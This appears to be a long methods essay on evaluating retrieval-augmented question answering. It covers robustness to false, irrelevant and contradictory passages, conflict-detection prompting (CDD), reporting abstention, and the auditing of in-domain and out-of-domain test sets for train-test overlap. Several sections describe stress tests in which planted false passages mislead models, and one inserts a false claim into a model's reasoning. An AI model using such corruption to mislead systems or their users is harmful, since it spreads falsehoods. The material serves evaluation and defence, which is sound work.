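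### Uninformative passages and false ones

False passages usually reduce accuracy much more than irrelevant ones. *Parameters vs. Context* (Huang, Sun and colleagues, 2026) compares a model's performance when given several kinds of passage with its performance when given the question alone. The table gives exact-match scores for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct with an ordinary RAG prompt. ConFiQA pairs questions with both true and deliberately altered passages, and ExplainPE is a medical dataset whose retrieved text is mostly irrelevant.

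| Passages | Question alone | With passages |
|---|---|---|
| True (ConFiQA, single-hop) | 31.67% | 74.35% |
| Contradicting each other (from ConFiQA) | 29.67% | 59.50% |
| Mostly irrelevant (ExplainPE) | 64.45% | 62.21% |
| False (ConFiQA, single-hop) | 32.31% | 11.31% |

Irrelevant text lowered scores by about two points, and false text lowered them by 21. Contradictory passages still helped overall, presumably because one side of each contradiction was true. The rows use different questions, so the exact differences aren't closely comparable, but the order makes sense. The model can answer from memory when a passage is irrelevant, whereas a false passage contains an answer that may seem better supported than the remembered one.

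Yang, Ma and Du (2026), in *RAGStress*, tested this on one set of questions. They had Claude 3 Haiku turn 14,042 multiple-choice exam questions into short reference articles, then write 12 corrupted versions of each, for a total of 182,546 documents. There were four kinds of corruption at three levels of severity:

- Factual corruption replaces the correct answer with a plausible wrong one.
- Contradiction asserts a wrong answer outright.
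- Numeric typos change figures but leave the correct answer in place.
- Relevance poisoning replaces the content with filler on the same topic.

A search filter controlled which version the retriever could return, so the retriever and the index stayed the same throughout. Five models answered 700 questions under 15 conditions. Llama 3.1 8B scored 98.6% with clean articles and 27% with factually corrupted ones, well below its 42.3% without retrieval.

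Across the models, corruption that made the documents false did substantially more harm than corruption that only made them less useful. Accuracy without retrieval did not predict how well a model coped with corrupted documents. Its loss has to be measured separately, as the difference from its own score with clean documents:

$$\Delta = \text{Acc}_{\text{clean}} - \text{Acc}_{\text{corrupted}}$$

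Yang, Ma and Du also ran a condition in which the retriever could return any version of an article. They warn against treating accuracy in this condition as the worst case, even though about 79% of the retrieved documents were corrupted. With five documents per question, the model would see about one clean article on average, and a document with a numeric typo still gives the correct answer. A test of how badly the system can fail would use only false documents, because accuracy on a mixed collection estimates performance only for that particular mix.

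The articles are unusually direct because each one comes from a test question and states its answer, so changing that answer puts a wrong answer to the question directly in the text. A false sentence in a long, otherwise accurate document could do less harm.

### When following a false passage is a success

Following a false passage counts as a success in some tests and a failure in others, and ConFiQA has been used in both kinds. *Context-DPO* (2024) introduced the dataset to test whether models follow the passage they are given. The paper calls an answer "faithful" if it agrees with the altered passage and "stubborn" if it gives the real-world fact. Huang and colleagues use the same altered passages but count only the real-world answer as correct. A model that always followed the passage would get a perfect score on the first test and close to zero on the second.

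Entity substitution alters a passage to trace the source of the model's answer, so the answer should change. A robustness test makes the same alteration to imitate an error in the document collection, so the answer should stay the same. Both scoring rules are reasonable, but a model can't do well on both unless it can tell which test is being run.

Evaluators need to state in the prompt whether the model should follow a passage that conflicts with what it learned elsewhere, and score answers against that rule. If a user asks what a contract or a novel says, the model should report it despite the conflict. If the user wants to know a fact about the world and the passages are only a means of finding it, the model should reject a passage it has good reason to think is false.

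*RAG-Stress* (a separate benchmark, despite the similar name) shows how much the rule matters. Zhou's team altered one assertion in a passage to support a chosen wrong answer. One prompt told models to treat the documents as the main source of truth even if they seemed mistaken, and the other let models override the documents with prior knowledge. The misleading rate is the share of questions that a model answered correctly without passages but answered with the planted answer when given them. The table shows four of the 15 systems on TriviaQA, averaged over three positions of the altered text.

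| System | Told to trust the documents | Allowed to override them |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 15.9% | 5.9% |
| GPT-5.6 | 20.3% | 8.3% |
| Llama-3-8B | 38.3% | 26.0% |
| Search-R1 | 49.6% | 41.3% |

Every system gave the planted answer more often when told to trust the documents. The average increase was 10.9 to 13.5 points on the three main datasets. In a check on two models, paraphrasing the two instructions left the effect about the same size.

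Calling the first column a misleading rate is debatable, because a model that adopts the planted answer there is following the prompt. GPT-5.6 did so on only about a fifth of the questions. The second column measures robustness more fairly, because those models were allowed to reject the passage.

In a further check on two 8-billion-parameter models, the stricter instruction to trust the documents increased the adoption of planted answers by 14.0 and 9.7 points. When the passages were accurate, the instruction didn't detectably help the models correct answers they had got wrong from memory.

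The position of the false statement also mattered. Across the 15 systems, models told to trust the documents gave the planted answer 37.0% of the time on TriviaQA when it was near the end of the text, compared with 31.4% near the beginning and 30.3% in the middle. An evaluator should therefore vary the position or keep it the same for every system.

### Asking the model to look for a conflict

If models can reject false passages when allowed to, a more detailed prompt might help them do it better. Chen, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *Does RAG Know When Retrieval Is Wrong?*, who are not the team behind ClueAnchor, tested a prompt called Context-Driven Decomposition (CDD). It asks the model to work through five steps:

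1. Extract the answer that the passage implies.
2. State the answer from its own knowledge.
3. Compare the two.
4. If they conflict, find the claims responsible and check them against established history or science.
5. Give the most reliable answer.

The Epi-Scale benchmark has 2,250 items, drawn equally from HotpotQA, Natural Questions and the fact-checking dataset FEVER. Each item has a clean version and an adversarial one. Gemini 2.5 Flash wrote the adversarial passages by swapping an entity, shifting a date, adding a logical contradiction or adding distracting evidence. In a manual check of 200, 92% contained a genuine conflict. The table shows Gemini 2.5 Flash's accuracy on the adversarial items.

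| Prompt | Entity swap | Logical contradiction | Temporal shift | Distractor evidence | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Question alone | 43.7% | 40.7% | 50.0% | 44.4% | 44.7% |
| Standard RAG | 58.4% | 56.0% | 68.8% | 68.8% | 63.0% |
| RAG with step-by-step reasoning | 62.0% | 61.3% | 63.2% | 68.1% | 63.7% |
| RAG with a conflict-aware instruction | 79.3% | 75.4% | 70.0% | 69.2% | 73.5% |
| CDD | 88.0% | 83.2% | 71.3% | 69.9% | 78.1% |

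The conflict-aware instruction was to use the passage unless it contradicted well-established facts. This instruction alone accounts for 10.5 of CDD's 15.1-point gain over standard RAG. The other 4.6 points come almost entirely from entity swaps and logical contradictions, where the model has a specific false claim to find. On shifted dates and distracting evidence, CDD was only slightly ahead of standard RAG, and the difference could be due to chance.

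Even the 4.6 points may not be due to the five steps. The conflict-aware prompt ruled out written intermediate reasoning, which CDD requires. Chen, Qian and colleagues did not test warning the model about conflicts while letting it reason in its own way, so the gain could come from combining the warning with any kind of reasoning.

They tested a sham version with five empty steps, such as restating the question and listing the names in it. It scored 40.1%, which they take as evidence that the type of decomposition matters. But a good sham should score about the same as standard RAG, and this one scored 23 points lower. They acknowledge that it may have produced answers the scoring script couldn't read. It also had the model restate the false passage and then answer "based on the context". The result shows that adding steps isn't enough, but it doesn't isolate what the steps in CDD contribute.

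### The cost on clean passages

CDD was 67.2% accurate on the clean items, while standard RAG was 84.9% accurate. The CDD prompt opens by telling the model that it is resolving conflicts, which may have led the model to find conflicts where none existed and reject correct passages. Chen, Qian and colleagues combine clean and adversarial accuracy in a harmonic mean, and the two prompts score almost the same on it, at 72.2% and 72.3%.

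A harmonic mean treats the two kinds of passage as equally important, though few document collections are half false. If *p* is the share of items with a false passage, the two prompts are equally accurate overall when:

$$84.9\,(1 - p) + 63.0\,p = 67.2\,(1 - p) + 78.1\,p$$

The solution is *p* ≈ 0.54, so on these figures CDD gives more correct answers only if more than half of the passages are corrupted. The conflict-aware instruction might be a better compromise, but its clean accuracy is not reported.

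Using CDD only when a conflict seems likely could avoid this drawback. In one version, Gemini first rated how strongly the passage contradicted its own answer, and the system used CDD when the rating was high. The system used CDD on 30% of the adversarial items and reached 68.5% accuracy. The expected accuracy from choosing 30% of the items at random is 67.5%, so the rating was hardly better than chance at finding the items where CDD helps.

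CDD's accuracy was also higher with adversarial passages than with clean ones, which is strange for a test of resistance to false evidence. On entity swaps it scored 88.0%, although Gemini could answer only 43.7% of those questions without passages. CDD can't have reached that score just by rejecting the passage and relying on memory, unless the extra reasoning greatly improved its recall. Even standard RAG did better with the adversarial passages than with none.

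Many of these passages must still contain useful evidence. Chen, Qian and colleagues give this explanation and add that string matching may have credited some hedged answers. Epi-Scale therefore partly tests whether a model can recover the truth from a damaged passage, a useful skill but a different one from resisting a passage that is consistently false.

The harder case was tested with 500 questions from TruthfulQA, a dataset built around common misconceptions. Each question came with a single passage that asserted the misconception, for instance that cracking your knuckles causes arthritis. Standard RAG answered 15.0% of the questions correctly, and CDD answered 62.0%. This is a large improvement in the worst case, but without running the questions without passages, it isn't clear how many of the errors the passages caused.

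### Whether the written reasoning controlled the answer

CDD produces a written account of how the model resolved the conflict. To test whether that account affected the answer, Chen, Qian and colleagues inserted a sentence into it saying that there was no conflict and that the model would trust the context completely. Gemini's accuracy fell from 78.1% to 28.0%, a relative drop of 64%. With ordinary step-by-step reasoning, the same sentence lowered it only from 63.7% to 61.1%, a relative drop of 4%. CDD raised the accuracy of Claude Haiku 4.5, Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 on the adversarial items by 2.2, 4.6 and 2.6 points, but corrupting the reasoning changed their accuracy by only −3% to +7% in relative terms, with slight increases for Sonnet and Opus.

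The prompt improved the Claude models' answers, but there is no clear evidence that the written steps determined those answers. The models may have settled on an answer before writing the steps, or noticed that the inserted sentence was wrong and ignored it. The written reasoning clearly affected Gemini's answers, but 64% is probably an overestimate of the effect. The inserted sentence contains both a false claim about the conflict and a commitment to trust the passage, so Gemini may have followed it as an instruction. Inserting only a false claim would separate the effect of the reasoning from that of following an instruction.

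In another test, the researchers cut off Gemini's reasoning after the second step, and its accuracy fell to 32.6%, below the 44.7% it scored from the question alone. This suggests that the cut disrupted the answer format as well as the reasoning.

Gemini 2.5 Flash wrote the adversarial passages, answered the questions and rated the conflicts, so the results may partly reflect how one model responds to its own writing. With standard RAG, Gemini scored 63.0% on these passages, while the Claude models scored between 76.0% and 79.4%. The Claude models may have more of the relevant knowledge, or Gemini's falsehoods may mislead other models less than they mislead Gemini. Distinguishing these explanations would require adversarial passages written by several models.

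Each result also comes from a single run, and a hosted model's responses can vary between runs even at a temperature of zero. The study includes no paired tests of the gains for Claude. Haiku's gain of 2.2 points is a net difference of about 50 of the 2,250 questions. Chance in the choice of questions could plausibly explain this gain only if the two prompts gave different results on more than about 650 questions. Ruling out variation in the model's responses would still require repeated runs.

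### Rewording the question and the passages

A system can also fail because of how a question is worded. An evaluator can test this by misspelling a word in the question, swapping in a synonym or rephrasing it. Testing the generator separately requires keeping the passages fixed, because if the retriever runs again on the altered question, a fall in accuracy may come from worse search results.

Evaluators can paraphrase a passage without changing the answer it contains to test whether the model depends on familiar phrasing. They can also remove or change the answer while keeping most of the words, which tests whether the model responds to the passage's content or only to its apparent relevance.

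The expected response then depends on what the model knew beforehand, so the scoring has to use its question-alone run.

| Change to the input | Model was right without passages | Model was wrong without passages |
|---|---|---|
| Question reworded, passages unchanged | correct answer | correct answer |
| Passages reworded, answer still there | correct answer | correct answer |
| Answer removed from the passages | correct answer | decline |
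| Answer replaced with a false one | correct answer | decline |

The robustness score is the share of altered inputs that get the expected response. The prompt has to permit that response. For example, if the prompt restricts the model to the passages, a model that declines when the answer is missing is following its instructions, even if it could have answered correctly without them.

The bottom-right cell is the hardest to justify. Someone who has never heard of Michael Shelley and reads one plausible biography calling him a dentist has no reason to refuse to answer. A model can be expected to decline only if something reveals the falsehood, such as a contradiction with another passage. False passages should therefore have their own score, with separate figures for questions that the model could and couldn't answer before reading them.

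### Reporting accuracy and abstention together

A system can appear robust because it declines to answer whenever the passages look doubtful, and accuracy alone doesn't distinguish a refusal from a wrong answer. In the TruthfulQA test, for example, the 38% of CDD's responses that weren't correct may include refusals and hedges as well as misconceptions.

Accuracy on attempted questions alone has the opposite problem, as results for three commercial RAG products in *Why RAGs Hallucinate* (2026) illustrate. The last two columns below are calculated from the first two, assuming that the first two cover the same questions.

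| System | Correct when it answers | Declined | Correct, all questions | Wrong, all questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI RAG | 98.0% | 3.3% | 94.8% | 1.9% |
| CustomGPT.ai | 97.5% | 11.1% | 86.7% | 2.2% |
| Gemini RAG | 97.0% | 0.2% | 96.8% | 3.0% |

The three products look almost equally accurate when they answer, but how often they decline to answer differs by a factor of more than 50. OpenAI's system gives the fewest wrong answers and Gemini's gives the most correct ones. On these figures, OpenAI's is preferable to Gemini's if a wrong answer does more than about twice as much harm as a correct answer does good.

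Evaluators should report the shares of correct, wrong and declined answers to the same questions under four conditions: the question alone, clean passages, irrelevant passages and false passages. Results with clean passages show whether a method became robust by discounting all passages, as CDD's 18-point loss showed it had. With false passages, evaluators should also separate wrong answers that repeat the planted falsehood from other wrong answers, because only the first kind shows that the passage misled the model.

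## Deciding which test sets count as out of domain

Papers on retrieval-augmented question answering usually sort their test sets into in-domain and out-of-domain groups, and treat a good out-of-domain score as evidence that a method generalizes. A test set usually counts as in domain if the method was trained on questions from the same dataset. Because the label depends on the training data, the same test set can be in domain in one paper and out of domain in another.

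The rule also relies on dataset names. *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (Mucsányi, Kirchhof and colleagues, 2023) describes out-of-distribution generalisation more strictly, as accurate performance on data "not represented in the training set". A dataset that is not named in the training mix can fail this stricter condition if most of its questions come from datasets that are.

### One test set, several labels

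The table shows how six recent papers label the same datasets. A dash means the paper doesn't use the dataset as a test set.

| Method | Training questions | NQ | TriviaQA | 2Wiki | MuSiQue | PopQA | Bamboogle |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ClueAnchor | NQ, TriviaQA, SQuAD, HotpotQA, 2Wiki | in | in | in | out | out | – |
| PyRAG | NQ, HotpotQA | in | – | out | out | out | out |
| Role-Agent | NQ, HotpotQA | in | out | out | out | out | out |
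| Proof-of-Use | HotpotQA, 2Wiki | out | out | in | out | out | out |
| PRISMA | HotpotQA, 2Wiki, MuSiQue | out | – | in | in | – | out |
| Steering agent | ASearcher-Base-35k | in | in | in | in | in | in |

PyRAG (Shi and colleagues) answers a question by writing and running a short Python program that performs searches. *Role-Agent* (Wang, Ma and colleagues, 2026) uses one model as both the agent and part of its training environment. *PRISMA* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) splits the work between models that plan, answer and check. The steering agent (Shen and colleagues) monitors a search agent and sends it advice.

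All six papers count HotpotQA as in domain, but they disagree about every dataset in the table, mostly because their training mixes differ. Shen and colleagues, in the last row, seem to classify test sets by search environment instead. Their training set, ASearcher-Base-35k, combines existing multi-hop questions with questions that AI agents wrote, yet they count all seven Wikipedia test sets as in domain, including PopQA, whose questions need only one fact. Training and in-domain testing both use the same local server with a 2018 copy of Wikipedia, while the three out-of-domain benchmarks are harder and require an online search engine.

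The training mix can be hard to establish. In their main text, Shi and colleagues name only HotpotQA as training data for PyRAG, but their appendix lists 79,168 questions from NQ and 8,757 from HotpotQA. The HotpotQA count may be an error, because 8,757 is exactly the size of NQ's development set and HotpotQA has about 90,000 training questions. If they used all of HotpotQA's training questions, about half of the training mix was multi-hop instead of a tenth, and multi-hop test sets such as 2Wiki were closer to the training data than the appendix indicates.

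A comparison needs to label each test set as in or out of domain separately for each method, because the methods may have been trained on different data. Ma and colleagues put NQ and TriviaQA in their out-of-domain table because Proof-of-Use was not trained on them, but they note that both are in domain for DeepResearcher, which is in the same table.

### Where the questions came from

BeerQA shows most clearly why a test set's name is not enough to decide whether it is out of domain. In *Answering Open-Domain Questions of Varying Reasoning Steps from Text*, Qi, Lee and colleagues (2020) wanted a benchmark on which a system could not know in advance how many searches a question needed. They combined SQuAD Open (SQuAD's questions without their source paragraphs) with HotpotQA and wrote 530 new questions that each require at least three Wikipedia pages. One names the character Daisy Buchanan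 and asks how many counties are on the island where her story takes place. Answering it requires getting from Buchanan to *The Great Gatsby*, then to Long Island, then to its four counties.

| Source of BeerQA's questions | Training | Development | Test |
|---|---|---|---|
| SQuAD | 59,285 | 8,132 | 8,424 |
| HotpotQA | 74,758 | 5,989 | 5,978 |
| Newly written | 0 | 0 | 530 |
| All sources | 134,043 | 14,121 | 14,932 |

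Only 3.5% of the questions in the BeerQA test set are new. Chen and colleagues trained ClueAnchor on SQuAD and HotpotQA, which supply at least 96% of BeerQA. A random sample of 3,000 test questions would include about 106 new ones, and a sample from the development set would include none.

SQuAD Open uses SQuAD's original development set for testing, so Qi and colleagues had to take their SQuAD development questions from its training set. A model trained on the original SQuAD may already have seen some of those exact questions with their answers.

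MuSiQue also overlaps with common training data, because the single steps in its chains come from older datasets, including SQuAD and NQ. A model trained on those two datasets may therefore have been trained on a step of a MuSiQue question, even if not on the whole chain. Conversely, PRISMA trains on MuSiQue and treats NQ as out of distribution, although some of MuSiQue's steps began as NQ questions.

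PopQA is further from the usual training sets because many of its questions are about subjects whose Wikipedia pages get few monthly views. But PopQA and 2Wiki both use templates and Wikidata, so a PopQA question about who directed a film may resemble one step of a 2Wiki question.

Every one of ClueAnchor's five out-of-domain test sets has a relative in its training mix.

| Test set | Closest training data | What they share | What is new |
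|---|---|---|---|
| BeerQA | SQuAD, HotpotQA | Nearly all the questions | 530 questions with three or more steps |
| MuSiQue | SQuAD, NQ, HotpotQA | Single steps, and the need to link facts | Longer chains |
| WebQuestions | NQ | Short questions from Google users | Simpler wording, answers from Freebase |
| SearchQA | TriviaQA | Quiz knowledge | Clues written as statements |
| PopQA | 2Wiki | Templates and Wikidata facts | Obscure subjects, single facts |

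Calling PopQA or MuSiQue out of domain is reasonable if the reader knows what has changed. The label is misleading for BeerQA.

### Repeated questions inside a standard dataset

Even within one dataset, the test questions may not be new. *Question and Answer Test-Train Overlap in Open-Domain Question Answering Datasets* (Lewis, Stenetorp and Riedel, 2020) compared the test and training questions of three randomly split datasets. No test question was an exact copy of a training question, but many were similar to one.

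They measured overlap in two ways. Answer overlap is the share of test questions whose answer also appears as the answer to a training question, after normalising case, punctuation and articles. A script can calculate this. Question overlap is the share of test questions that have the same meaning and answer as a training question. To measure it, three annotators checked 1,000 test questions per dataset against up to 50 training questions with similar answers.

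| Dataset | Answer overlap | Question overlap |
|---|---|---|
| NQ | 63.6% | 32.5% |
| TriviaQA | 71.7% | 33.6% |
| WebQuestions | 57.9% | 27.5% |

The NQ test question "who plays max voice in a goofy movie" differs by one word from the training question "who does max voice in a goofy movie". Of 100 matching pairs examined more closely, 81 differed by only one or two words. TriviaQA has higher answer overlap partly because it accepts an average of 13.7 versions of each answer, compared with 1.2 for NQ.

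The next table shows exact-match scores on NQ for systems trained on NQ. The original RAG system and Fusion-in-Decoder both retrieve passages, while T5-11B and BART answer from their parameters alone. The nearest-neighbour system finds the most similar training question and returns its answer.

| System | All questions | Repeated question | Repeated answer only | Neither repeated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
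| Original RAG system | 44.5% | 70.7% | 34.9% | 24.8% |
| Fusion-in-Decoder | 51.4% | 71.3% | 48.3% | 34.5% |
| T5-11B | 36.6% | 77.2% | 22.2% | 9.4% |
| BART | 26.5% | 67.6% | 10.2% | 0.8% |
| Nearest neighbour | 26.7% | 69.4% | 7.0% | 0.0% |

Repeated questions contribute about 23 points (0.325 × 70.7) of the original RAG system's 44.5, or roughly half of its correct answers. The nearest-neighbour system does as well as BART overall, even though it can't answer anything its training set doesn't contain. An in-domain NQ score therefore partly measures how well a system has memorized its training questions.

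These overlap rates apply to the full training sets, and many methods use only part of one. For ClueAnchor, Chen and colleagues started with 20,000 NQ questions and kept about a third of their questions overall, which would leave roughly 6,700 of NQ's 79,168. If they chose these at random, a test question with one duplicate in the full training set has an 8.5% chance of having that duplicate in ClueAnchor's training data. Lewis, Stenetorp and Riedel found an average of 2.8 duplicates for each repeated NQ question, which raises the chance that ClueAnchor trained on at least one to at most about 22%. So only around 3% to 7% of NQ test questions would have a duplicate in ClueAnchor's training data. PyRAG's appendix lists the whole NQ training set, so the full 32.5% applies to PyRAG.

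### New combinations and new entities

A question without a duplicate can still be new in different ways. Liu, Lewis and colleagues (2021), in *Challenges in Generalization in Open Domain Question Answering*, broke each question into parts: the question word, the verb, any entities with a Wikipedia page, and other details. If *S*(*q*) is the set of parts in a test question *q*, they sorted questions into three categories:

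- **Overlap:** a single training question contains every part in *S*(*q*).
- **New combination:** the training set contains every part in *S*(*q*), but no single training question contains them all.
- **New entity:** *S*(*q*) includes a Wikipedia entity that appears in no training question.

For example, "when is the next scandal episode coming out" is a new combination. The training set has a question about the next episode of another series, *Fairy Tail*, and mentions *Scandal* elsewhere. Software proposed the categories and four annotators checked them, leaving 2,539 of NQ's 3,610 test questions with a confirmed category.

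| System, exact match on NQ | Overlap (837) | New combination (1,105) | New entity (597) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original RAG system | 75.8% | 30.4% | 37.7% |
| Fusion-in-Decoder | 78.9% | 40.0% | 47.7% |
| T5-11B, no passages | 81.5% | 17.5% | 12.6% |

The systems that retrieve passages did better on new entities than on new combinations, while T5-11B did worse on new entities. This makes sense because a search can supply facts about an unfamiliar entity, but a model without passages must have learned them in training. Liu, Lewis and colleagues also replaced the new entities, in both the questions and the passages, with entities from the training set. Scores barely changed, so unfamiliar names were probably not the main difficulty.

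If the same holds for current models, an out-of-domain test set with many new names is not necessarily hard for a retrieval system. New combinations of familiar parts may be harder, and they also occur in in-domain test sets. However, the systems in this study are much weaker than current models and learned most of their question-answering behaviour from NQ.

A well-known entity can still be new to the training set. WebQuestions has only 3,778 training questions, so many well-known people and places count as new entities there. An auditor should record both whether an entity is new and how widely known it is, which PopQA measures by page views.

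### What can change between training and testing

Two test sets can both be out of domain for unrelated reasons. The table lists six kinds of change and shows which ones occur in ClueAnchor's out-of-domain tests.

| What changes | Example | In ClueAnchor's out-of-domain tests? |
|---|---|---|
| Question style | From search queries to *Jeopardy!* clues | Yes, mainly in SearchQA and PopQA |
| Number of steps | From two linked facts to four | Yes, in MuSiQue |
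| Entity popularity | From famous people to obscure ones | Yes, in PopQA |
| Corpus | From Wikipedia to medical abstracts | No, every test searches Wikipedia |
| Topic | From general knowledge to biomedicine | Very little |
| Date | From old facts to events after the model's training | No, all five datasets appeared by 2022 |

The shared corpus matters because the method is partly learning to handle one kind of document. Wikipedia articles have a standard structure, usually define their subject in the first sentence, and rarely contradict each other. SearchQA originally came with search engine snippets, which would have tested the method on a different kind of text, but Chen and colleagues replaced them with Wikipedia passages so that every dataset used the same retrieval setup. This makes the scores easier to compare but the test less varied. A method can do well on all ten test sets without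 being tested on news reports, forum posts or a company's internal documents.

Some papers change the corpus. Ma and colleagues tested Proof-of-Use on two biomedical datasets, BioASQ and PQArefEval, and gave the agent a medical research search tool that it had never used in training. The topic, documents and tool changed together, so the result can't show which of them an agent struggles with. Shen and colleagues changed the search engine and the difficulty of the questions in their three out-of-domain benchmarks. They also switched the scoring from token F1 to a language-model judge, so their in-domain and out-of-domain scores are on different scales.

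To find out which change matters, an evaluator has to hold the others fixed. BeerQA, for example, combines questions from SQuAD Open, which uses full Wikipedia articles from 2016, and HotpotQA, which uses only the introductions of articles from 2017. Qi and colleagues matched the questions to a single, more recent version of Wikipedia and dropped 40,977 whose source pages had disappeared or changed too much. Otherwise, a model could have guessed how many steps a question needed from the style of the text.

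Date is the easiest change to overlook. Shi and colleagues, Shen and colleagues and the PRISMA team all search a 2018 copy of Wikipedia, which is older than the models they test. The models' pretraining data probably included most of it, so they can answer many of the questions from memory even if the training mix contains no similar questions.

### PRISMA's topic-specific sets

The PRISMA team tried to create a larger change by writing its own questions. The five sets cover chemistry, food, games, geography and music, with 150 questions each. Every question requires linking two facts or comparing two things. One question, for example, is which Japanese city has the headquarters of the company that created *Super Mario Bros.* The questions come with accepted answers but no gold passages, so a system must find the evidence among 21 million Wikipedia passages.

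Software checked the 750 questions for missing fields and duplicates, and two experts reviewed them for clarity, correctness and the intended reasoning. The PRISMA paper reports that all 750 passed, but at least one example printed in the paper is flawed. It asks which country's capital the longest river in Africa flows through, and gives the answer as Egypt. Sudan is also correct, because the Nile flows through its capital, Khartoum.

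Writing new questions avoids the direct copying that affects BeerQA, but the questions take the same two forms as HotpotQA's, linking and comparing, and the evidence also comes from Wikipedia. HotpotQA draws on all of Wikipedia, so its training questions already include plenty about bands, games and rivers. The main difference is therefore the share of questions on each topic. Chemistry is probably the least familiar of the five topics, but the printed example is about who historically sought the element with atomic number 79, and a model trained on enough text to identify this as gold can answer with little searching.

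The team doesn't report comparing its questions with those in HotpotQA, 2Wiki and MuSiQue. Checking for duplicates within the new sets can't detect overlap with these benchmarks, and a researcher who writes a question about the Beatles and the Rolling Stones may reproduce an existing one by accident. The sets are also small. A score of 75% on 150 questions has a 95% margin of error of about seven percentage points.

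### Auditing a test set against a training mix

An evaluator can replace the in-domain/out-of-domain label with a short audit. Most of the steps are automatic, and sampling a few hundred questions keeps the manual work manageable.

1. **List the training questions.** Include every dataset, split and number of questions, and trace merged or synthetic datasets back to their sources. The retriever needs its own list, since its developers may have trained it on questions from the test set.
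2. **Trace the test questions.** Record which older dataset or database each one came from. This step alone identifies the problem with BeerQA.
3. **Search for duplicates.** For each sampled test question, collect the training questions with similar wording or the same answer, and have people judge whether any of them asks the same thing. Searching by wording as well as by answer catches questions such as "when is the next episode", whose answers change over time.
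4. **Check the steps of multi-hop questions.** Break each question into single steps and search for those separately. A new chain may consist entirely of old questions.
5. **Sort the remaining questions.** Separate those with new entities from those that combine familiar parts in a new way.
6. **Run a nearest-neighbour baseline.** Return the answer to the most similar training question. Any correct answers must come from overlap or luck, so a high score means that the test set is not very new.
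7. **Describe the change.** Compare the style, number of steps, entity popularity, corpus, topic and date of the test questions with those of the training questions.

The sample size limits what the duplicate search can establish. If annotators find no duplicates in a random sample of *n* questions, the true rate is below about 3/*n* with 95% confidence. A sample of 300 with no duplicates found therefore rules out a rate much above 1%, provided the search would have found any duplicates.

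The evaluator should then report accuracy separately for questions with and without overlap, and describe the test set next to its label. For ClueAnchor and the BeerQA test set, the description could be "BeerQA was not a named training set, but about 96% of its questions come from SQuAD and HotpotQA, which were both in the training mix. The corpus is the same."

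## Comparing methods across in-domain and out-of-domain results

A method that scores lower on out-of-domain test sets may still generalize well, because those sets can be harder for every model. An evaluator can check this by testing a model that was not trained on the task on the same questions. Chen and colleagues compared ClueAnchor with plain RAG, which uses the same Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct model and retriever without that training. Their main results for Llama are below, with accuracy in percent.

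| Test set | Question alone | Plain RAG | RA-DIT | RAG-DDR | ClueAnchor | ClueAnchor's gain over plain RAG |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| NQ | 35.47 | 43.40 | 50.90 | 50.83 | 54.67 | 11.27 |
| TriviaQA | 70.90 | 75.63 | 79.57 | 84.37 | 83.33 | 7.70 |
| 2WikiMultihopQA | 35.40 | 49.23 | 56.70 | 57.43 | 63.70 | 14.47 |
| HotpotQA | 32.97 | 49.80 | 50.10 | 55.00 | 61.03 | 11.23 |
| SQuAD | 18.33 | 38.70 | 40.40 | 42.60 | 45.83 | 7.13 |
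| In-domain average | 38.61 | 51.35 | 55.53 | 58.05 | 61.71 | 10.36 |
| SearchQA | 69.77 | 62.00 | 78.37 | 75.97 | 82.80 | 20.80 |
| PopQA | 25.90 | 48.93 | 57.43 | 60.23 | 62.60 | 13.67 |
| BeerQA | 26.40 | 46.63 | 48.07 | 52.43 | 56.20 | 9.57 |
| WebQuestions | 38.05 | 37.70 | 46.20 | 45.95 | 48.90 | 11.20 |
| MuSiQue | 8.54 | 15.08 | 13.33 | 20.79 | 24.67 | 9.59 |
| Out-of-domain average | 33.73 | 42.07 | 48.68 | 51.07 | 55.03 | 12.97 |

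RAG-DDR's NQ score is corrected from the 53.83 printed in the paper. ClueAnchor scores highest on nine of the ten sets with Llama and on all ten with Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct.

### Gaps and gains

ClueAnchor scores 6.68 points lower out of domain than in domain. Plain RAG scores 9.28 points lower on the same sets, even though Chen's team didn't train it and the domain labels therefore don't apply to it. This suggests that the raw gap is largely due to the out-of-domain sets being harder. Most of that difference comes from MuSiQue, without which plain RAG's gap is only 2.5 points.

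The gain over plain RAG is more informative because it compares two systems on the same questions. For a group of test sets *G*, it is the average difference between the method's accuracy and plain RAG's:

$$\text{gain}(G) = \frac{1}{|G|} \sum_{j \in G} \left( p_j^{\text{method}} - p_j^{\text{plain}} \right)$$

| Method, Llama | In-domain gain | Out-of-domain gain | Out-of-domain gain without BeerQA and SearchQA |
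|---|---|---|---|
| RA-DIT | 4.18 | 6.61 | 5.08 |
| RAG-DDR | 6.69 | 9.01 | 8.42 |
| ClueAnchor | 10.36 | 12.97 | 11.49 |

All three methods gain 2.3 to 2.6 points more out of domain than in domain. Because the difference is so uniform, it probably comes from the test sets and not from anything specific to ClueAnchor. SearchQA accounts for most of the difference. Passages lowered the untrained model's score on SearchQA from 69.8% to 62.0%, so part of ClueAnchor's 20.8-point gain there comes from reversing that drop.

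A separate reason to leave out BeerQA is that it consists almost entirely of SQuAD and HotpotQA questions. ClueAnchor's gain on BeerQA, 9.57 points, falls between its gains on those two datasets, as expected from a mixture. Without BeerQA and SearchQA, ClueAnchor still gains slightly more out of domain than in domain with Llama. With Qwen, the two gains are almost equal, at 8.65 points in domain and 8.68 out of domain.

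These figures suggest that ClueAnchor keeps most or all of its advantage on datasets outside its named training mix, as long as the evidence comes from Wikipedia. They don't show that it works better on unfamiliar datasets. The gains vary so much between datasets that the 2.6-point difference between the in-domain and out-of-domain groups is only about one standard error. Harder test sets also leave more room for improvement, so it helps to compare the share of plain RAG's errors that ClueAnchor removes. That share is 21% in domain and 22% out of domain, or 17% on the three remaining out-of-domain sets.

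Plain RAG is also an imperfect measure of difficulty. Chen's team used Llama, which Meta may have trained on questions from popular datasets such as NQ. That would raise the in-domain baseline and leave later methods less room to improve on it.

### Checking the printed numbers

Chen and colleagues report an NQ score of 53.83 for RAG-DDR and an average of 54.56 over the ten datasets, but the ten printed scores average 54.86. Their noise table gives ClueAnchor's lead over RAG-DDR on NQ as 3.84 points, which implies a score of 50.83 for RAG-DDR. That score would make the average exactly 54.56, so 53.83 is almost certainly a typo.

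Correcting the error in the printed score increases ClueAnchor's lead on NQ from 0.84 to 3.84 points. With 3,000 questions, a lead of 0.84 points could easily be due to chance.

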